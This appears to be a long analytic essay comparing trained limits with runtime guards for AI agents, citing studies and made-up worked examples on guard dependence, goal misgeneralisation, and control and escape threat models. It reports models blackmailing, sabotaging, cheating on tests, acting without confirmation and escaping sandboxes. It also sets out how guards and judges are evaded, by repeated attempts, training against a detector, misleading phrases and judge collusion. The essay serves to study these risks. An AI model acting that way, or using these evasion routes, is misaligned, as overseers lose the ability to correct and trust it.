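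Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a small strategy game, using a mask that blocked invalid moves such as giving orders to an empty square. The agents scored 40 on every map with the mask, but when it was removed after training, they scored 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest. On the largest map they gave about 150 orders to invalid squares per game, in games of at most 200 steps. These orders only wasted time, but an agent that had learned as little about avoiding deleting archives could do real damage.

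*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested both removing a guard and adding one in the same experiment. A simulated drone had to follow a figure-eight path while staying within limits on position, speed and tilt. The guard was a filter that predicted whether a command would lead to a violation and, if so, changed the command only as much as needed to prevent it. The maximum score was 250.

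| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, with a small penalty for each correction | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, with a penalty ten times as large | 211 | 211 |

The agent in the second row did best with the filter and could hardly fly without it. The larger penalty solved this on average, though the results without the filter varied widely. Agents from every version of the training still broke the limits once the filter was off, so the larger penalty alone did not make the drone safe.

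Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and concluded that agents trained with a runtime guard "sometimes" come to depend on it. In a two-dimensional docking task, agents trained with a guard succeeded 92% of the time with it and 34% without it. Removing the guard made no difference in the pendulum task. Agents with identical training set-ups also varied, depending on the random numbers used in training.

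Hamilton and colleagues found that agents were less likely to depend on the guard when they lost points each time it intervened. But agents that trained with no guard, and lost points for actual violations, were consistently among the best when tested without one. A developer who expects to deploy an agent unguarded may do better to train it that way, if mistakes in training are harmless.

A theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why an agent comes to depend on a guard. It concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only when that action could lead to a state from which failure might be unavoidable. An agent that trains and runs behind the same perfect filter can do as well as the best agent that never fails, so safety need not reduce performance in the long run. But when the filter replaces an unsafe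 action with a safe one, the agent receives the safe action's reward. If that is the best reward available, training gives the agent no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe action. The guarantee covers the agent and filter together and does not extend to the agent alone.

### Meeting a guard for the first time at deployment

The first row of the drone table has the opposite mismatch. The agent trained without a filter, and adding one lowered its score from 222 to 200. Such agents tend to push against a limit repeatedly while the filter corrects them, which makes the drone's movements jerky.

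A language model can do something similar by repeating a blocked command, but it can also read an explanation. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) placed a fixed-rule guard around five models that had not trained with it. The models worked on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company.

| Guard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Blocks without giving a reason | 68.9% |
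| Blocks and gives the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

Explanations led agents to repeat fewer blocked calls and to correct more actions after a denial, 48 instead of 34. Four of the five models completed more tasks with explanations than with bare denials. The largest model completed fewer, 71.2% with explanations and 75.9% without. The differences are small, and each model attempted each task only once per version, so some may be due to chance.

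Some denials leave the agent nothing useful to do. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues allowed agents to read data but not change it. The guard cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, even when denials came with explanations. Success stayed the same in the telecom part of the benchmark, where harmless tasks didn't require changing data, so the loss elsewhere probably came from the permissions and not from how the agents responded to denials.

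Guards can also do more than refuse. The one in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) can tell the agent to proceed, refuse or revise its plan, and can advise it on which part to drop. On the server, it could tell the agent to go ahead with its own temporary files but leave out the archive. Without such advice, the agent might try something worse, as sometimes happened in Ray's experiments.

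### How much protection two layers add

If a trained limit makes harmful attempts rare and a guard stops most of the rest, the simplest estimate of the remaining harm multiplies the two rates:

harmful actions per task = attempt rate × miss rate

Nobody has published an attempt rate that would fit agents in general, so suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, or 10 times in 10,000 tasks. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for auto mode on real overeager actions. At that rate, an average of 1.7 of the 10 attempts get through, and the confidence interval for the 17% gives a range of about 0.9 to 3. Using the 5.7% miss rate from Anthropic's artificial data leaks instead gives 0.57, so the choice of test set alone changes the estimate threefold.

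The estimate assumes one attempt per task. Suppose a blocked agent tries up to twice more in other ways, and the guard has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt. The chance that an attempt gets through rises to 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, which would mean 4.3 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks. An agent that stops when blocked can therefore be safer than one that first attempts harmful actions equally often but keeps trying.

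It is tempting to conclude that if better training cuts attempts tenfold, harm will also fall tenfold, from 1.7 to 0.17. That would be true if training removed easy and hard cases in equal proportion. But suppose that 8 of the 10 attempts are obvious, such as deleting a colleague's archive with no excuse, and 2 are subtle, such as deleting it after an instruction that could be read as permission. These made-up miss rates average 17%:

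| | Attempts before | Attempts after | Miss rate | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 8 | 0 | 5% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Subtle | 2 | 1 | 65% | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** | | **1.7** | **0.65** |

Attempts fall by a factor of 10, but harm falls by a factor of only 2.6. The guard's overall miss rate rises from 17% to 65%, even though the guard is the same.

This pattern is likely, because most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to, and an agent can easily make the same mistake. In Yang and colleagues' tests, stating the permitted scope helped both the agents and the checkers, which suggests that both had made mistakes because they lacked that information.

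Developers can also benefit from the overlap. If training removed one of the two subtle attempts and none of the obvious ones, attempts would fall by only 10%, but harm would fall by 38%, from 1.7 to 1.05. The most valuable training examples may therefore be those the guard gets wrong. To find them, developers need another way to judge actions, such as having people review a sample of those the guard allowed.

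The multiplication also assumes that the runtime software only removes harmful actions. Software that can choose actions may add harmful ones, as happened when Mujtaba and colleagues used their classifiers to push penalty-trained agents towards harm.

### Using one detector for both jobs

A developer with a good detector of harmful actions may want to use it both to subtract reward during training and to block actions at deployment. Penalising interventions made agents less dependent on their guards in the drone and docking experiments. But training with a detector favours actions the detector doesn't flag, whether or not they are harmful.

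In the server example, suppose the detector flags some ways of deleting the archive but misses others, and each flag subtracts 12 points. A flagged deletion is then worth −2, A is worth 6, and an unflagged deletion is still worth 10. The agent therefore has a reason to give up only the deletions that the detector flags.

If a detector misses 17% of the same 10 attempts per 10,000 tasks, and training removes every attempt it flags, 1.7 attempts remain. The same detector misses all of these at deployment, so as many harmful actions get through as with the guard and no extra training. A different detector with the same miss rate, but with errors independent of the first's, would let through only 0.29.

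The result would be worse still if a quarter of the flagged attempts turned into unflagged ones instead of disappearing. About 3.8 harmful actions would then get through, more than twice as many as before training. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter on its actions.

Training might also have a better effect. An agent that loses points for some deletions may become more careful about all of them, including those the detector would miss. The detector's flags disappear in both cases, so developers can't use them to tell which effect training had. This is a strong argument for Shah and colleagues' suggestion that developers monitor training without training on the results.

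Leaving out the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. If a guard blocks actions during training without penalising them, an attempt that gets past it still earns a reward of 10 while a blocked one earns nothing, so an algorithm that maximises reward directly will favour the attempts that get through. Q-learning that records the executed action would not create this incentive, but the theory doesn't yet establish what language models would learn.

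Using the same guard in both training and deployment weakens it less if it follows fixed rules. If the owner check is correct and covers every route to the files, it flags every deletion of another person's files, so training cannot favour deletions that the check misses.

For a judging guard, developers can keep a second detector out of training, ideally one built from different data and a different model so that it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. They can sample the agent's actions before and after training and run both detectors on each sample. If the first detector's flags almost disappear while the second still finds as many harmful attempts as before, the agent has probably learned to evade the first detector rather than to stop attempting harm.

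## Which limits hold in unfamiliar situations

A second detector can reveal that an agent has learned to evade the first, but only on the tasks that developers sample. Sooner or later an agent meets a task unlike any of them. Critics of trained limits expect those limits to do worse there than guards, and their argument has three premises:

1. Training settles an agent's behaviour only in the cases it covers.
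2. Several dispositions usually fit those cases equally well.
3. Deployment includes cases in which those dispositions lead to different actions.

If all three are true, good behaviour in training doesn't tell developers which disposition the agent has acquired.

Suppose the server agent trained where every file carried its owner's name, under an impact penalty that made A worth more than B. It then moved to a server with unlabelled archives in a shared folder.

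| Disposition | Choice on the training servers | Choice on the new server |
|---|---|---|
| Leave anything a colleague might need | A | A |
| Leave files that carry someone else's name | A | B |
| Free as much space as possible | B | B |

Training can remove the third disposition because it gets less reward. The first two get the same reward on every training server, so training can't select between them.

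The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misspecification, in which people give a model an imperfect proxy for what they want, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. An agent that relies on names has misgeneralised, and the penalty itself is not at fault. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the second premise precisely: training is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. It proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside those distributions, but not that it will.

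### Coins, gems and keys

The classic demonstrations come from small video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still dodged enemies competently, so it had lost the goal but not its skill. This is potentially worse than incompetence, because a skilful agent can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal.

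Researchers rewarded an agent in a maze game for reaching a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

A third game is closer to the subject of power because it involves acquiring a resource. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful, and the agent learned to collect them for their own sake. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, it routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

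Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere in the level. The first premise is therefore too strong. Agents can extend what they learn to cases that training never covered, provided that some of the training cases distinguish between the competing goals.

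### Why the starting point matters

When no training case separates two dispositions, something other than the reward has to decide between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simple version of this. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. The mixture as a whole earns r̄, the weighted average. Reinforcement learning adjusts a score behind each weight at the rate

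wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Any policy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears. If two policies tie for the best reward r\*, the logarithm of the ratio between their weights changes at the rate

(w₁ − w₂) · (r\* − r̄)

While any worse policy remains, r\* is above r̄, so whichever of the two started ahead increases its lead. If the server agent begins with a slight tendency to go by names, training strengthens that tendency even though going by names doesn't change the reward.

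Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model with two personas. "Alice" answered questions under the label A and refused the same questions under the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on label A alone, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under A and fell from 40% to zero under B. Because the researchers deliberately built in both personas, the experiment shows that training on one set of tasks can wreck behaviour on another, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

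If the starting point matters this much, developers have a reason to work on it directly.

### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

The main reply to the critics is that a model can learn principles, which cover cases nobody listed. For example, "Don't destroy what other people rely on" applies to an unlabelled folder as well as a labelled file.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their test scenarios gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training, measuring the amount of each in tokens (words or pieces of words).

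| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training is quite unlike the test. This training matched the best result with a small fraction of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained by Anthropic on scenarios like the test itself. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Narrow training left the gap that critics predict, but broader training closed a good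 part of it.

Some failures remain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four further kinds in leading models that act as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

OpenAI's work on rewarding good traits also supports the reply. Jagadeesh and colleagues first rewarded these traits only in conversations about health, which made up 5% of the training data. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large gain but still a poor score. When they instead used conversations from many domains and rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on the representative tests, so the gains came from the reward rather than the subject matter.

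Other attempts have failed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested midtraining, a stage in which a model reads many specially written documents before it learns to act as an assistant. One model read 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another read the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped the stage. The first two differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The difference mostly faded in realistic conversations, and on agent tasks all three behaved about equally well. This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, used only one collection of fictional scenarios and gave the models no safety training afterwards. But the two results rule out the idea that reading about good conduct is enough by itself.

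### What 2% of the examples can do

The most direct test of all three premises is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), where models chose which crew a made-up trading company should send on a run. A model could follow the company's seven-clause charter or pick the cheapest crew. Before learning the job, one model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on as many about dispatchers who maximise profit.

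Both models then trained on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. In a second version, 164 of those examples, or 2%, favoured the motive opposite to the one in the documents. The test used cases where the two motives conflicted.

| Documents | Follows the documents' motive after ambiguous examples | After 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
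| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column supports the reply, since the documents determined what the model did where the examples left it open. The second column shows how fragile this effect was. Talking to the model would not have revealed the change, because the model that no longer followed the charter could still recite it and endorsed it about as often as the model that did follow it.

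In CoinRun, 2% of levels did much to correct the agent's goal, and here 2% of examples overturned a goal. The systems are very different, but the explanation is probably the same. When most of the training data fits both dispositions, the few cases that separate them have a great deal of influence. Developers of the server agent should look for unlabelled folders to include in training and worry about even a handful of examples in which deleting a colleague's archive earned full marks.

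Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that its worked examples had not demonstrated. The examples covered five clauses of the charter, and two more appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained without documents about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without giving examples of anyone following them. The models did apply principles beyond the demonstrated cases, but not reliably enough to protect something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of an archive. Baines and colleagues note that leading companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

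### Rules under training that rewards breaking them

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it rules, and some of that later training may accidentally reward breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, deliberately rewarded rule-breaking to measure what remained of the earlier training.

The researchers started with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and gave it a constitution with five rules. Three were serious: avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America. The original model lacked these preferences, so it was easy to check whether training had worked. The researchers trained the model on documents about the rules, then on answers that followed them, and finally through reinforcement learning with a judge that compared its answers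 with the constitution. After this small-scale character training, the model almost always picked the preferred cheese, and it cheated less than the original on one set of tasks.

The first test rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written in one particular style. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60% in the same time and caught up by step 120. When Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate still reached 65%. The delay didn't come from the constitution's rule against harm, because a model that had learned the constitution without that rule showed about the same delay.

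In 92% of the models' harmful answers, the written reasoning referred to the rules but argued that they didn't apply, for example because a makeshift blade is "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning did this in only 34% of its harmful answers. Someone monitoring the reasoning could treat such excuses as a warning sign.

The second test used coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. On one benchmark, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% during training, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution didn't help. But on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks and not covered by the new rewards, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original.

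On one of the two coding benchmarks, monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. This is the pattern described in the previous section, in which training removes the obvious cases and leaves the hard ones for the guard to catch.

Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave no reasons for their rules, constitutions that said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and constitutions that derived the rules from American interests. The reasons made little difference. This seems to conflict with the results of Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, but they measured how far good behaviour spreads, not how well it withstands rewards for bad behaviour, and they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it. National interest is also an odd reason to avoid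 harm, and the experiment used one fairly small model, one character-training run per constitution, and far stronger pressure than a careful developer would apply. I would not read it as proof that reasons are useless, but the result makes it hard to believe that any constitution, once learned, will keep working without further safeguards.

### Agents that never learned to ask

Asking before acting is a simple form of restraint that should suit unfamiliar situations well. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to do this in a simulated office with tools for email, calendars and tasks. Each tool has a declared effect: computing, reading, writing, or doing something irreversible. The instructions require the agent to confirm before any irreversible action and to ask when it lacks necessary information.

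On familiar kinds of task, training raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 53% to 99%. Kovalenko and Redchych then added tasks in which two contacts share a first name and the agent has to ask which one the user means. Guessing correctly without asking counted as a failure. The untrained model and all nine trained variants in the comparison scored 0% on these tasks. In one kind of task, a trained agent invited the wrong person to a meeting 22 times out of 45.

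Some variants were trained on pairs of actions that contrasted asking for a missing detail with guessing it. They still never asked when they had to choose between two people. The untrained model never asked either, so training had failed to create the habit, not destroyed it.

A second test moved the agents to an online shop with tools they had never used. The untrained model already showed some restraint there, so training could reduce that restraint.

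| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed | Irreversible actions without confirmation, in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 83% | 24 |
| Same, with effects in the tool descriptions and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| Same as the second row, plus declining when a tool is missing | 78% | 42 |
| Same as the second row, plus declining when no tool fits | 74% | 64 |

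Training made the agents better at shopping but less likely to ask before paying. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the agents had come to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. Describing each tool's effect helped only slightly, and the drop from 24 to 19 could be chance. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, training the agents to decline made them more reckless with money.

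These models are tiny compared with those OpenAI and Anthropic train, and larger models may well generalise better. Still, the shop is a mild change, because the instructions were the same and "confirm before anything irreversible" plainly covers a purchase.

### What a cap counts

A fixed-rule guard could have held all of those purchases until the user confirmed them, whatever the agent had learned, as long as someone had marked the payment tool as irreversible. It could not have caught the confusion between the two contacts named Anna, because a meeting with the wrong one looks the same as any other meeting.

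The argument for guards in unfamiliar situations relies on the first of these facts. A cap of $500 a day depends on a running total, so a strange request or a misleading web page can't change the result. But the argument works only if the guard covers the actions that matter and the quantity it checks still means what it meant when someone wrote the rule. Toyoda and colleagues' measurements of bypassed controls are relevant to coverage. These made-up cases show several ways the quantity's meaning can change.

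| Rule | What changes | What the guard then allows |
|---|---|---|
| At most $500 of payments a day | A new tool starts monthly subscriptions, and the guard counts only the first payment | 25 subscriptions at $20 cost $500 today and $6,000 over a year |
| At most 1,000 hours of rented computing a day | The price rises from $0.50 to $5 an hour | Up to $5,000 a day instead of $500 |
| Transfers of at most 500 units a day | The account, which held dollars, now also holds shares worth $40 each | Up to $20,000 a day |

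The counter works perfectly in every row. What has broken is the link between the number and the harm it was supposed to limit.

Ray's proof that a gate can enforce caps assumes a fixed, finite list of action types, and a new tool may add one that isn't on the list. An operator can prepare for this by blocking anything the rules don't mention. Ray builds this default into the class of rules that a program can analyse, where any input without a matching rule counts as a violation. The subscription tool would then stay blocked until somebody wrote a rule for it. A false block is inconvenient, but it shows the operator that something has changed.

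Blocking unknown actions doesn't help when the price of computing rises, because renting an hour of computing is the same action as before. The operator could set the cap in dollars and look up the current price, but the guard would then depend on the price data. A trained limit might do better here, because a model that has learned why the cap exists could detect the tenfold price increase and check with the operator.

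### Judging guards on unfamiliar data

A guard that makes judgments has also learned from examples, so the critics' three premises apply to it as much as to the agent. Such guards have sometimes performed very poorly in tests on unfamiliar data.

*GuardNet* (2026) tested a widely used detector of malicious prompts. The detector's F1 score, which ranges from 0 for catching nothing to 1 for making no mistakes, was 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 examples that were new to it. The result calls for some caution because GuardNet is itself a rival detector, and so large a drop suggests that the second test may also have posed a different task. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar but less extreme pattern when it compared guard models on published and novel prompts. It attributes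 the gap to overfitting: the published prompts are openly harmful and easy to match to a pattern, while the novel ones require the guard to understand their context.

Guard models' performance also depends on the kind of harm. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), their average F1 under Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The models generally erred toward letting harmful content through rather than blocking acceptable content.

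All three studies concern text, not the actions of agents. The closest comparison for actions is between Anthropic's own test of auto mode, where the miss rate was 17%, and Ji and colleagues' test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where it was 81%.

A statistical guarantee doesn't remove the problem, because Ray's holds only if new violations resemble the past ones used to set the threshold. Suppose a guard misses 5% of the familiar kinds of violation, and one new violation in ten is of a kind that its judge never flags. The miss rate becomes

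0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

The assumption covers only violations, so the limit on misses still holds if the ordinary work changes but the violations don't. However, the guard may start to block many acceptable actions.

An attacker can change the violations deliberately. Ray considers one who can alter the text that the judge reads and so raise its miss rate by up to η at each step. If the operator has calibrated the guard to keep the risk of any violation in a run of H steps below δ, the guarantee weakens to

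risk ≤ δ + H · η

With δ at 5% and ten steps, an η of 20 percentage points gives a limit of 205%, which rules nothing out. The operator can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if η is below δ/H, which is half a percentage point here. The misleading phrase that Ray tested added far more than that for most judges.

### When someone else runs the model

The situation can also change when a different person or company takes over the model. Even if the tasks stay the same, the new operator may want different things from the agent. They can also change more than the tasks, and how much more depends on what they control.

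| What the new operator does | Runtime guards | Trained limits |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a new prompt for a hosted model | Stay in place, unless the operator may switch them off | Stay, but may weaken |
| Runs downloaded weights on another machine | Stay behind | Travel with the weights |
| Trains the downloaded weights further | Stay behind | May weaken or disappear |

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the first row by adding prompts that told a model to act as a bad medical adviser. On five health tests, an ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The average for a model with the special training in good traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, and this model responded to helpful prompts just as well as the ordinary one. Restraint learned in training can therefore partly withstand a new operator's instructions.

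Trained limits have their clearest advantage in the second row. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control the software that people put around them, so the developer can only supply limits within the model.

A determined operator can also remove this kind of limit. Khursheed and colleagues did so with gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model, by training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Sixty training steps raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 8% to 82% in the chosen style.

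Jagadeesh and colleagues found more resistance when they trained models to give bad medical advice, but mainly outside medicine.

| Test | Fall in score without the special training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's aims and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

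The harmful training produced most of its intended effect in both models, but it changed the rest of the second model's behavior much less. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from a lot of reinforcement learning rather than from the good traits in particular.

An operator can weaken a trained limit without meaning to. Kovalenko and Redchych wanted a safer, more efficient assistant, but their training more than tripled the number of unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop. In the experiments on gpt-oss-20b, the preference for America often faded during later training, even though that training didn't reward anything against it. A company that downloads a model and trains it on its own records could lose some restraint in the same way, and the model might still describe its rules correctly when asked. The company would need to retest the agent's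 actions after each round of training and install its own guards, because the original developer's guards don't come with the downloaded model.

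## Which limits hold as systems become more capable

A stronger model on the same server may find choice D, which frees more space than A and which nobody thought to penalise or block. Critics of guards and critics of penalties both expect the method they criticise to fail when a model finds an option that nobody foresaw.

### The case against guards

The argument against guards has two premises:

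1. A guard stops only the routes that it closes or recognises.
2. More capable systems find routes that the guard's designers did not foresee.

If both are true, a guard that never changes gives less protection as agents improve. Suppose one harmful plan in 1,000 would get past a guard, and the agent can tell which. If the agent considers n independent harmful plans, the chance that at least one would get past the guard is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

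| Harmful plans considered | Chance that at least one gets past the guard |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

The guard is equally good in every row, and only the agent's search gets longer.

Bostrom therefore considered capability control a temporary and auxiliary measure at best, and thought people would eventually have to master motivation selection. Carlsmith quotes him as writing of a boxed superintelligence that "sooner or later, it will out."

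Carlsmith identifies the core problem as superhuman strategies, meaning ways of gaining power that people either could not have come up with or cannot recognise as a problem while they are under way. People can't block the first kind in advance, and a reviewer won't stop the second.

Review also costs money and takes time. Suppose an operator can afford to check one action in ten, chosen at random. A clumsy agent that needs 20 actions to take over the server has a 12% chance of avoiding every check, while a skilled agent that needs only three has a 73% chance. An agent that acts quickly may also finish before anyone responds to a check that caught it.

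Some evidence supports the second premise. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing, and that Anthropic and Meta separately reported models getting out of sandboxes. But a failed guard doesn't always mean that the agent found a way past it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, so that access was never blocked.

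### Removing a channel

Designers can remove a channel without foreseeing how an agent would use it. If the server has no network connection, every plan that needs one fails, including plans that no person could have thought of. For those plans, the one in 1,000 becomes zero, and a longer search doesn't help. This is the best reply to the argument against guards. Carlsmith recommends limiting an agent's tools, information and communication channels, among other measures.

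The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Without an internet connection, the model could not have reached them over the internet, whatever it had planned. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

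The reply is weaker when the agent needs the channel for its work. An agent that answers customers' emails has to write to people, and a more capable one may be better at manipulating them. People also want more capable agents largely so they can hand over bigger jobs, which tend to require more access, so the pressure to restore channels grows with the agent's ability. Removing channels therefore works best for narrow jobs.

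### Proving that the guard has no flaws

A stronger agent may look for bugs in the guard's software. Anderson wanted his reference monitor to be small enough for people to analyse completely, which is a severe restriction. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Carlsmith recommends using formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, wherever possible. AI models that write such proofs could make this practical for more guards.

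Defenders can use a proof that software is secure even if they don't trust the model that wrote it. Carlsmith worries that an AI asked to strengthen a system might deliberately leave weaknesses in it. But a separate program checks each step of a proof, so a dishonest model can't pass off an invalid one. People still have to make sure that the theorem covers the properties they need and that the software runs in the conditions the proof assumes.

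People still have to choose which rule to verify. Even with a perfect proof, an owner check would let the agent delete the archive if the colleague had saved it from the agent's account. It would also allow D if D broke no written rule.

### Stronger judges

Guards that judge an agent's behaviour can improve along with the agent, since both use language models. Carlsmith points out that judging is also easier than designing, because a judge only has to recognise bad behaviour as it happens, while a designer has to anticipate every way it could happen.

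Even with that advantage, the judge may not keep up. Ray found that judges did not improve steadily with size, so an operator who buys a bigger judge may not get a better one. The operator could instead use a copy of the agent, which would be at least as capable. But if the agent is secretly working against its operators, the copy may be too, and could approve the agent's actions.

Carlsmith discusses several precautions against collusion between the agent and the judge. Operators can plant synthetic bad actions among the real ones and check that the judge flags them. They can also restrict communication between agent and judge, and reword the agent's output before the judge reads it, which makes hidden messages harder to pass. These measures seem useful for today's systems. Carlsmith considers them "extremely dicey" for a superintelligence, because an agent with superhuman strategies for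 escaping the guard would probably also have superhuman strategies for colluding with the judge.

Testing has a similar difficulty. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, provides good evidence only if it is about as capable as the agent and tries hard. Even then, the red team may miss a weakness that the agent finds.

Carlsmith concludes that restricting options is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that these systems could help people develop better limits. He expects that a superintelligence would also need reliably good motives. He therefore gives guards a larger role than Bostrom did, though for a limited period. The argument against guards applies strongly to judges and lists of forbidden actions, but much less to a missing network connection or a simple cap on spending.

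### The case against penalties

A penalty measures influence imperfectly, and an agent that searches harder is more likely to find an action whose influence it underestimates. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives the example of an agent that researchers rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering them.

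On the server, suppose D earns a reward of 10 and really has as much impact as C, 0.9, but the measure gives it only 0.05. D might do this through a second program, as in the subagent problem. A's reward is 6 and its measured impact is 0.1, so the scores are:

A: 6 − 0.1λ

D: 10 − 0.05λ

At λ = 12, A scores 4.8 and D scores 9.4. Raising λ widens the gap, because A loses points twice as fast as D. No value of λ leads the agent to choose A.

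The table of harmful plans applies here too, if the impact of one plan in 1,000 is badly underestimated. Training adds another problem, because when an agent happens to try D, the algorithm rewards D and makes it more likely next time. An action that gets past a guard at deployment usually leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Supporters of trained limits can reply that the penalty is only a way to teach the agent. If the agent has come to care about leaving other people's things alone, it will reject D even though the formula underrates D's impact. Greater capability then helps, because a stronger model is better at working out whose files it has found and what would happen if it deleted them.

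Thorstad is optimistic for a related reason. He argues that as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, they become less likely to draw wildly wrong lessons from their training. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It replied that it would not, because its aim was to eradicate suffering and save lives.

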